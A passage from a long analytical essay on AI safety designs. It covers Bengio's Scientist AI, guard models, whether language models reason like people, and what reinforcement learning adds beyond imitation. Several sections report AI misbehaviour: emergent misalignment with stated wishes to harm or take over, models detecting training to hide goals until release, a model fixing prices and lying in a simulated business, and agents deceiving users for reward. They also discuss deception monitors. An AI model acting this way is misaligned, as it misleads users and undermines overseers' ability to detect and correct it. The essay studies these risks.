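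In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. A second copy of the predictor would then estimate whether publishing the answer could do harm. This removes the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts, but publishing the forecast may make it wrong. If a bank has a 20% risk of failing when nobody sees a forecast, announcing that figure might be enough to start a run.

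The 2026 design treats publishing a forecast as an action and has the predictor estimate its effects. When several forecasts would each be accurate if published, software outside the predictor chooses between them using rules that people wrote and can inspect. The people who write the rules still have to decide whether to favour the forecast that saves the bank, which gives them a good deal of influence.

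### Competition from agents

Companies want AI systems that do the work, and a predictor only gives advice. In Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio calls it a false choice to say that people need agents to enjoy the benefits of AI. A system that suggests experiments can speed up medical research while people run the laboratory. This argument works well for science but is weak for a business that wants to automate its accounts department. In an interview relayed by Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledged that most leading laboratories still favour agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

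His other answer is that if companies insist on building agents, Scientist AI can act as a guard on those agents. He told The Guardian that the guard must be at least as smart as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if the guard is that capable, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. It also argues that a guard can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system.

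The first objection seems too strong, because a company might want an agent that has practiced long tasks and still want an equally knowledgeable system to check its work. The added computation is a more serious problem. A guard as large as the agent could double the computation needed if it checked every step, far more than OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds. The second objection is a good reason not to rely on the guard alone, and *AI Safety* proposes combining it with independent checks and controls.

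Neither answer stops a competitor from running an agent without a guard. Bengio also wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

### LawZero's work so far

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. TRT World reported its funding as $30 million. *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article published by Be Giant in November 2026, gave $40 million. The two figures roughly match if the second is in Canadian dollars. Bengio plans to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

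The institute's main result is the mathematical safety argument of July 2026. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing power for "training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale", which suggests that much of the system was still at an early stage. The 2026 paper specifies what the software that labels the data must achieve but doesn't give a finished method. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues said that the techniques they planned to use for generating theories had been tried only in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

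LawZero has also published an experiment on ordinary language models. Its researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out some of the numbers or by adding random noise, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, they could also learn to distinguish blanking from noise. Developers have used blanking during training and sometimes add noise when they run a finished model, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. A system with hidden goals could use that knowledge to behave well until its release. This gives some support to Bengio's worries about current models, but the experiment doesn't test his alternative.

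Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the idea more directly by training an existing language model further on labelled data with the Scientist AI objective, to see whether its reasoning becomes safer and more accurate. This would be quicker than training a predictor from scratch, but the model would start with the human habits that the full design is meant to avoid.

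## Whether systems trained on human text think as people do

Bengio wants to keep human habits out of AI systems, while Cohen and Hutter count on those habits for safety. Both positions assume that a system trained on human text comes to resemble people. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) disputes this. GPTs, the language models behind ChatGPT, are trained to predict what people write, and Yudkowsky argues that this is a different and harder task than writing it.

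Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633. A model reading the page is given 8,633 first, so it can predict the next number only by factoring it. If the primes had hundreds of digits, a computer could still multiply them instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. A scientist writes down the results of an experiment after seeing them, but a model predicting the results section would have to work them out in advance.

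Yudkowsky is right that pretraining keeps rewarding better predictions after a model reaches human ability, so human text sets no ceiling on what a predictor could learn. He also concludes that it would be surprising if such a model thought as people do. He compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to foresee their mistakes and can act them out without being prone to them herself.

His second conclusion is less secure. Commenters objected that people's own tasks also always leave room for improvement. Nobody plays perfect chess or perfectly predicts what their eyes will see next, so the difficulty of a task doesn't determine how a learner will approach it. A model may also stay far from the best possible predictions. Lists of primes are rare on the web, and on most web text a model can lower its loss by learning what people know, want and tend to say.

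One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* replied that the name "GPT" covers both a training task and the resulting model. The task is prediction, but the finished model is a simulator, because it produces text by sampling from its own predictions. However capable the model is, it still writes what the character it simulates would say. That is reassuring in situations that human text covers. In unfamiliar ones, the model's behaviour depends on how it produces its output, and further training may bring out abilities that it didn't show while simulating a character.

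### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model now several generations old, answered 36 + 59 without writing any working (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable property, and followed how one feature activates another.

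1. One route deals only with the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
2. A parallel route deals only with size. A feature for "about 36 plus about 60" activates a feature for sums near 92.
3. The model combines the two. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Children learn at school to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The routes traced in the model contain no carrying. Instead, the estimate of 92 settles the tens digit, because 92 is closer to 95 than to 85. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They think it learned to explain sums by simulating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them separately, as training adjusted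 its internal numbers. In this case the model imitated what people write about addition but didn't use the procedure they describe.

Wrong answers might not reveal the difference. If the size route produced 88 instead of 92, the model would answer 85, which a person would also get by forgetting to carry. But if it produced 102, the model would answer 105, and forgetting to carry never makes an answer too large.

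The last-digit feature was active in unexpected contexts, such as when the model predicted the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature does the arithmetic.

Other language models also add in unfamiliar ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a method resembling the movement of a clock's hand. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes models that write a sum from left to right and look only one digit ahead for a carry. Such a model would have trouble with 347 + 256. The first digit depends on whether the tens carry, and 4 + 5 makes 9, which carries only if the last digits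 do. Because the model doesn't look past the tens, it may write 503 instead of 603. People adding on paper avoid this problem by working from right to left.

These results show that the models don't use the school method, but not that they calculate differently from people. Many people doing 36 + 59 in their heads would add 60 and take away 1. The researchers did not compare the model with people doing mental arithmetic. The model has also memorised the sums of single digits, as most people have. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce distortions.

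The same researchers found that a model's steps were much more humanlike when it answered a medical question. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for her pregnancy and symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt never mentioned, and these led to the answer "visual disturbances". When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem that it had also represented. Doctors narrow down a diagnosis in much the same way. A single model's steps therefore seem to be more humanlike on some tasks than on others, perhaps because human concepts are most useful for predicting text that depends on them, as medical writing does.

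### Predicting people in psychology experiments

Psychologists have tried to make language models more humanlike. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected the results of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They described each experiment in words and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on the descriptions, training it to predict only the participants' choices. They called the resulting model Centaur.

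Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while the others assigned 56% or 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments outside its training data, including one on logical reasoning, a subject that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out.

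In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's choices correctly 64% of the time and a computer program's only 35% of the time, although the people and the program behaved alike statistically. So it had learned something more specific to people than a general ability to continue sequences.

But good predictions don't guarantee humanlike behaviour. A person might choose the left of two slot machines 55 times, notice that the right one now pays better, and choose that one 45 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right 98 times out of 99. If the program played on its own, though, it would never switch machines, which was the only intelligent thing the person did.

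*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on a task like this, in which the better option changed halfway through. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Llama's play looked more like the learner's than Centaur's did. In a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, Centaur kept following old rules and lost track of correct ones far more often than people do.

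The two groups disagree about a task in which people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play it unaided and found that it scored about as well as people and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of turns left did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. Both results may be correct, since Centaur could match people's average score and how much they explore overall without adjusting to the number of turns left as they do.

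This matters for using imitation as a safety measure, because a deployed system has to continue from its own earlier actions, not a person's. Namazova and colleagues' tests were small, and one relied on simulated data, but they measured the right property.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic argument that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism of thought and could probably fit any data with statistical regularities, whether or not people produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also criticises treating the replication of human behaviour as a sign of humanlike mechanisms. Binz and colleagues do have some evidence from inside the model, since its internal activity predicted human brain activity better after fine-tuning. But this is a correlation, and different procedures can track the same information.

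### Gathering evidence and using it

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, compared how people and models choose what evidence to collect and how they draw a conclusion from it. Each game has four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. The player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and must then name the biased one.

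At first each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. If a button shows red once, its chance rises to 37.5%, and if it shows red again, to 52%. The best strategy is to press the available button with the highest chance each time, and to name the button with the highest chance at the end. A player who does this wins 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the study won about 61%, roughly the same as the best model.

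Although their scores were similar, people and models had different strengths. Several models that reasoned at length drew conclusions from the evidence at least as well as people did. But every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one setting. Across the eight models tested with both short and long reasoning, long reasoning reduced losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor choices of evidence by only 3.0.

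Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a mathematical description of each player's habits, such as forgetting early evidence or favouring certain buttons. Longer reasoning made the models' habits more like people's, especially in how they drew conclusions. This counts against the idea that models always become less like people as they reason for longer. But it isn't strong evidence that models and people use the same process, because people are already fairly close to the best strategy, and any player who improves will tend to look more like them.

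### Characters learned from text

Arithmetic and slot-machine tasks test how a system works something out, but its aims and temperament could be humanlike even if its calculations aren't. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that this is true of today's chatbots, though they don't claim to have originated the idea. On their account, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and villains, and science-fiction robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to.

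The most striking support for this account comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly. After Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that the training makes the assistant more like the kind of character who would slip security flaws into someone's code, and that this shows in all its behaviour.

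The explanation resembles Bayes' rule. Suppose a model's assistant could be one of three characters, and the training examples show it inserting a flaw nobody asked for. The figures are invented.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of inserting a flaw | Weight after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 98% | 0.1% | 23% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 5% | 18% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 59% |

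In real training, each example changes the model much less, but there are many examples. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters would probably have written it, and the weights would hardly have changed. Consistent with this prediction, Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same insecure code didn't become broadly malicious if the prompts had explicitly asked for that code.

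Researchers also found a "toxic persona" feature inside a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had gone wrong in this way. By strengthening or weakening the feature, they could increase or reduce the bad behaviour. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in its pretraining text. This is better evidence than behaviour alone because it connects the change to something the model had learned from people's writing.

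Claude once told a customer that it would deliver a product in person, wearing a navy blazer. Marks and colleagues trace such remarks to the human characters in pretraining data. That explanation fits, since nobody would have trained Claude to make such an absurd claim. Claude's friendly manner is weaker evidence of human character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company also trains Claude to be warm and conversational, so the friendliness may reflect the developers' choices.

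### Telling a character from an alien process

Marks and colleagues contrast two extreme views of what produces the assistant's behaviour. In the first, the network is a neutral simulator and only the character it simulates has goals. In the second, the network is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from horror fiction. It plays the assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop.

| Test | A humanlike character | An alien process |
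|---|---|---|
| Train one bad habit | Faults that go with it in people appear too | The habit stays narrow, or the side effects follow no human pattern |
| Examine the network while it deceives | Activity resembles that for deceitful people in text | Activity resembles nothing in human text |
| Run the model outside a conversation | It continues documents without goals of its own | The same goals keep appearing |
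| Put it in a wholly new situation | It acts as such a person plausibly would | It may drop the character |

On the first test, emergent misalignment is evidence for a humanlike character. On the second, researchers have found that most features survive from pretraining, and one study estimated that under 1% were specific to later training. However, researchers may find it easier to recognise features that correspond to human concepts.

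The third test gives mixed results. Given plain text with no conversation around it, a trained assistant usually continues it as a base model would. But Marks and colleagues also wrote a message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide between a simple probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and ended the message before the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message instead of replying to it, it assigned a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the probability problem and 1% to the other. Over many such pairs of tasks, the base model was typically close to even. Either the assistant's preferences were affecting how it simulated other people, or the network itself had acquired those preferences. Marks and colleagues think observations like these don't settle the matter.

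The fourth test is the hardest to run, but it matters most for safety because a process unlike human thinking would pass the other three if it imitated the character well.

Language models with advanced mathematical ability have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and such strange mistakes might seem to disprove the account of models as humanlike characters. Marks and colleagues answer that a character in a novel may get a fact wrong because the author doesn't know it, so a model can have humanlike intentions and still carry them out badly. The reply is reasonable, but it means that inhuman errors can hardly ever count against the account. A better test is whether a model's intentions stay recognisably human as developers add more training on reward. That training increased greatly during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice the account becoming a worse guide to how models behave.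 They still expect that enough of it could create goals that belong to no character.

### Whether human faults are safer faults

Even a perfectly humanlike system could be dangerous, because people lie, hold grudges and seek power. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise profits in a simulated business, it agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations, as human businesses have done.

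Marks and colleagues reply that humanlike faults are at least familiar. If dangerous behaviour grows out of ambition, paranoia or resentment, developers know what to look for. Human writing also gives them an enormous number of examples of lying. Researchers can record a network's activity while it reads about deception, then watch for the same activity while the assistant works. Anthropic already uses this method to monitor for deception when it tests models before release.

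This is a good argument for preferring human faults to alien ones in systems of equal ability. Human faults are easier for people to find but no less harmful, and some human traits would be faults only in a machine. Most people don't want to die or have someone alter their minds, whereas developers need an assistant that accepts being switched off and retrained. Human writing contains few examples of that attitude, and the machines in its fiction are often worse examples than its people. When Claude Opus 4 was given the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, as in the standard cautionary tale about AI. Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training text, and cite an experiment in which more descriptions of good AI behaviour led to better-behaved assistants. If this works, the safest character would be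 one that developers deliberately made unlike a person in certain respects.

Looking for human faults can also miss deception in which no simulated character lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice lying, which a detector based on human lying might catch. Or it could learn to simulate Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be honest in saying he doesn't know, so the detector would find nothing, but the user would still be misled about what the model knows.

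## How far human data reaches and what trial and error adds

A developer who trained a system only to imitate people would give up whatever training with reward could have added. This precaution sacrifices little if reward adds little, but if reward adds a lot, cautious developers will have to compete with far more capable systems. Imitation by itself can do more than the word suggests, so the comparison has to start there.

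### Imitators that beat the people they copy

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained the kind of network used in language models to continue written records of chess games from Lichess. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. The models saw the moves and results, but never the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish. The models trained on players up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500.

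They did so only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favors the moves it predicts are most likely. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. Near zero, it almost always plays the single most likely move.

Suppose a model learns equally from three players, each of whom goes wrong in a different position.

| Position | Anna | Ben | Carla | Imitator at temperature 1 | Imitator near temperature 0 |
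|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Good move | Good move | Blunder | Right 2 times in 3 | Always right |
| Middlegame | Good move | Blunder | Good move | Right 2 times in 3 | Always right |
| Endgame | Blunder | Good move | Good move | Right 2 times in 3 | Always right |

At temperature 1, the imitator does exactly as well as the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact imitator of a group like this can never beat the group's best member. At a temperature near zero, the imitator in effect takes a majority vote, and the mistakes cancel. The gain is smaller if the players' mistakes are random. If each independently finds the right move 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If all three make the same mistake, the imitator makes it too.

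In the real games, lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 didn't outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player plays roughly like a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 isn't just random mistakes. They found that stronger groups' moves varied less, as this explanation implies, though they could measure this only in positions that come up often.

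So this effect is limited, and Zhang and colleagues say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A vote also works against originality, because a brilliant move that one player in 50 finds will lose to the ordinary move that the other 49 prefer. An imitator can still have a combination of strengths that no single person has, because it imitates people who are good at different things. Sampling at a low temperature also looks like a fairly safe way to exceed people, since it makes unusual actions rarer, while a quantilizer can make some of them more common. But if most people make a particular mistake, the system will always make it.

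### Reward without human examples of reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted to find out how well a language model could learn to reason without examples. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. DeepSeek's researchers thought that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored, and that a model trained to replicate them could do no better than its examples. They hoped that training with reward alone would let the model find better methods, including ones that people don't use.

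The reward had two parts with equal weight. One was outcome reward, and the other was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared each one with the rest of its group:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more likely in future if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. Leaving the format reward aside, if four of the 16 attempts are correct, A is about +1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training reinforces each correct attempt more strongly when correct attempts are rarer.

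Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly wrote "wait" and went back over its work. Accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the limit on answer length, so part of the gain came from allowing longer answers.

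This is a huge improvement, but R1-Zero is less of a fresh start than its name suggests. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, whereas R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and could solve nearly one AIME problem in six. A network with random parameters would have written gibberish, earned no reward and learned nothing. R1-Zero also reasoned in human languages, though it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Its results show that a model can do without a special set of human demonstrations once it has learned from human writing in general, but they don't show what reward would achieve without that writing.

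### Ability or reliability

A model that goes from 15.6% to 77.9% may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become better at solving problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

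1 − (1 − p)^k

One model might have a 1% chance of solving each problem, while another might always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest.

| Attempts per problem | 1% chance on every problem | Always solves the same 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 16 | 15% | 60% |
| 64 | 47% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

Anyone who wants an answer from a single attempt would choose the second model. But the first can solve far more of the problems when given repeated attempts, which a test that allowed only one would not show.

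*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that real models follow a milder version of this pattern. It compared models before and after training on outcome reward in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

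Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. A model may reach the right number by bad reasoning if it tries often enough, so they read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. They found at least one valid solution to most of those that the base models had solved. They also found that a base model assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems.

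They also tested distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. Distillation raised the share of problems the model solved, however many attempts it was allowed, so in this comparison imitation extended what the model could do and reward didn't. That is a point in favour of imitation as a way of learning, but distillation needs a stronger model to imitate, in this case DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained with reward.

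Reward might not work on the hardest problems because every attempt in a group can fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that every reward then equals the average, so A is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, all 16 attempts in a group fail 85% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, they all fail 98% of the time.

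Too little training might also explain the results, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model past its base model. *ProRL* (2025) took the opposite side of the dispute, claiming, as Cai and colleagues summarise it, that longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, reliability matters a great deal. A model's 256 attempts are useful only if something can pick out the correct one. For a mathematical proof in a formal language or a program with good tests, a developer could stay with imitation and use more computation to draw many answers and keep one that passes a check. This also limits the added risk, as with a quantilizer. Medical and political advice usually can't be checked this way, so the user needs the first answer to be good.

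### How reward could create new abilities

Nobody knows exactly how much ordinary mathematics a model's pretraining data covered, so it is hard to tell a new ability from one the model already had. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by making all the data themselves. They pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems that needed two to ten operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if the steps were also correct.

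On problems of up to ten operations, training with reward improved single attempts but not the share solved within 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, the result depended on the training material. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could still occasionally solve, produced real gains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call this range the model's "edge of competence". The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The researchers argue that both sides of the dispute are right about different problems. Standard mathematics tests contain a lot of material that pretraining has already covered, so reward can add little.

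They also tested whether skills carried over to a different kind of story, for instance from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Training with reward could take a model from two-operation problems in the new setting to 20-operation ones, but only if the two-operation problems had made up about 1% of pretraining. With 0.1% or none, it failed. The models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on these puzzles, so the percentages won't apply to a commercial system. The experiment does show that reward can greatly extend a model's abilities if pretraining provides a small start, and that it may fail otherwise.

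In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can come to solve problems that seemed beyond it by becoming more reliable at steps it can already perform. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and 128 attempts would usually all fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, and a few attempts are normally enough.

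This makes the dispute partly a matter of definition. A model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so someone who counts everything it might write as an existing ability will find very little that is new. For safety, how often a system succeeds matters more than whether its developers call the ability new. A system that could carry out a 50-step cyberattack once in a billion attempts poses little threat, but one that succeeds half the time is dangerous.

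Wang, Li and colleagues trained models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra and tested them on chains of two to five. The success rate on a chain was strongly related to the product of the success rates on its steps. Training sometimes made particular skills worse while raising the average reward, which may help explain why trained models fail some problems that their base models could solve.

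Other experiments suggest that models that know the individual steps can't always combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practising operations on data structures separately, such as inserting a number into a list, didn't teach models how to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reward improved performance on chains of three to five problems if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those, reward didn't help, although the model could do each part. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), training on combined tasks raised accuracy on longer, unfamiliar combinations by 37.8 percentage points, compared with 10.0 for training on the separate parts.

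Models can nevertheless generalise from some combinations to others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, but left out every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a longer version of it. The model learned to use that form anyway. Before this training, it could write such expressions but very rarely used them in the right puzzle, even with many more attempts.

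The results are reasonably consistent if reinforcement learning can extend and rearrange ways of combining steps that a model has begun to learn, but struggles to create the first one. Human text gives models a start on many of these, and a small number of added solutions can help where it doesn't. Cai and colleagues had a teacher write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve, fine-tuned the model on them, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. They ran three rounds of this on each of five models. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher may have supplied much of the new ability, so this is better evidence for combining imitation with reinforcement learning than for reinforcement learning alone.

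### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in a written answer where reward makes a difference. They gave 120 AIME problems to a small base model and a copy trained on outcome reward. On a single attempt, the base model solved 10.0% and the trained copy 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained copy's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised the score to 18.4%, which is about 90% of the gain from training.

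The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model begin that way recovered 35% of the gain. The word may be typical of text in which someone works patiently through a problem. Most of the remaining gain came from choices later in the answer, and inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule did not reproduce it.

With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. Much of the improvement in single attempts therefore doesn't require the loss of variety that usually comes with it. But 4% of tokens can redirect everything that follows them, and the mixture's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Choosing the right token at a turning point may also be the hardest part of solving a problem. The gain was modest, and the model had only four billion parameters.

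The 4% is an encouraging sign that reward may not make reasoning less human. In this model, reward mostly changed which of several humanlike continuations came next, and most of the text still came from a network trained by imitation. A much longer training run could change more.

### Learning that continues for months

All these experiments end with a fixed model, whereas people go on learning. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that pure imitation can't reproduce this continued learning. A model trained on a physicist's writing may reproduce what the physicist knows and how they think over a few minutes. It can also use new information in the text it is given. But a physicist who spends two years on a new subject develops concepts they didn't have before, and Byrnes doubts that a network with fixed parameters could do the same.

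Byrnes illustrates this with AlphaZero. Suppose developers train it by self-play to grandmaster level, a rating of 2,500, and save every version along the way. They then train an ordinary network to imitate the sequence of improvement, and ask it to continue to 3,500 without self-play or changes to its parameters. Byrnes is confident this would fail. The network might copy any one version of AlphaZero, but to copy the improvement it would have to carry out the millions of games and updates that produced it, all inside itself. He sees human progress in science over decades as the same kind of process.

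Byrnes argues that if developers add software that keeps collecting data and updating the parameters, the learning would come from that software and not from imitation, so an argument that imitation is safe would no longer cover it. In one of his examples, a system learns to play Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then goes on learning from the score, the kindness will soon disappear.

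Defenders of imitation reply that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. If it stops improving where the person would have improved, it is a bad imitation, and training could correct that. They accept that such a system would need a powerful way of updating itself, but say the updates could be aimed at imitating a learner more faithfully over longer periods instead of maximising a score. A model might also do some of its learning in writing. A Go position takes only a few hundred tokens, so a language model that can read 200,000 tokens at once could write out a couple of hundred positions, compare them and revise its evaluations.

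Some evidence suggests that networks can imitate learning on a small scale. According to *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, networks trained to imitate reinforcement learning algorithms can adapt to unfamiliar tasks without changing their parameters. However, they also copy the algorithms' faults, mainly that they improve gradually even when a faster route is available.

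The reply is right that imitation could, in principle, include copying a learner, but Byrnes has the stronger practical argument for now. Human text mostly records people's conclusions rather than the changes in their brains that led to them, and none of the experiments above comes close to imitating years of learning. If he is right, developers who want systems that make long-term discoveries will have to add another kind of training and find a separate argument for its safety.

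### What solved research problems can show

By late 2026, AI systems had reportedly solved open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. If the proofs are correct, the systems can't have copied the solutions from human text, because no human text contained them.

The proofs don't show whether reward caused the systems' success. The systems learned from human text, then from reward, and may have used a lot of computation on each problem. At least one worked with a mathematician. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a correct proof would have a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts, and a proof checker could pick it out. The published solution would look the same if training had raised the chance per attempt to one in two. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, have the same limitation because they measure the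 finished system, not what each stage of training contributed.

To separate the causes, a developer would have to give the base model and the finished model the same problems, checker and total computation. Yue and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they used open models. But those models dated from early 2025 and had at most 32 billion parameters, so they are too small and old to settle what training with rewards adds to the systems that now solve research problems. The companies that built those systems could run the test themselves. If the base model came close to the finished one, developers could get many of the same proofs by pairing a checker with a model trained only to imitate human data.

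## Whether training on reward produces aims nobody intended

Training on reward makes a system better at earning reward, which helps its developers only if the reward measures what they want. Silver and Sutton hope to keep the reward matched to what people want by building it from measurements and letting users' feedback adjust it. Steven Byrnes argued in his 2025 reply that a capable agent could earn such a reward by deceiving or controlling its user.

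### Why feedback may not repair the reward
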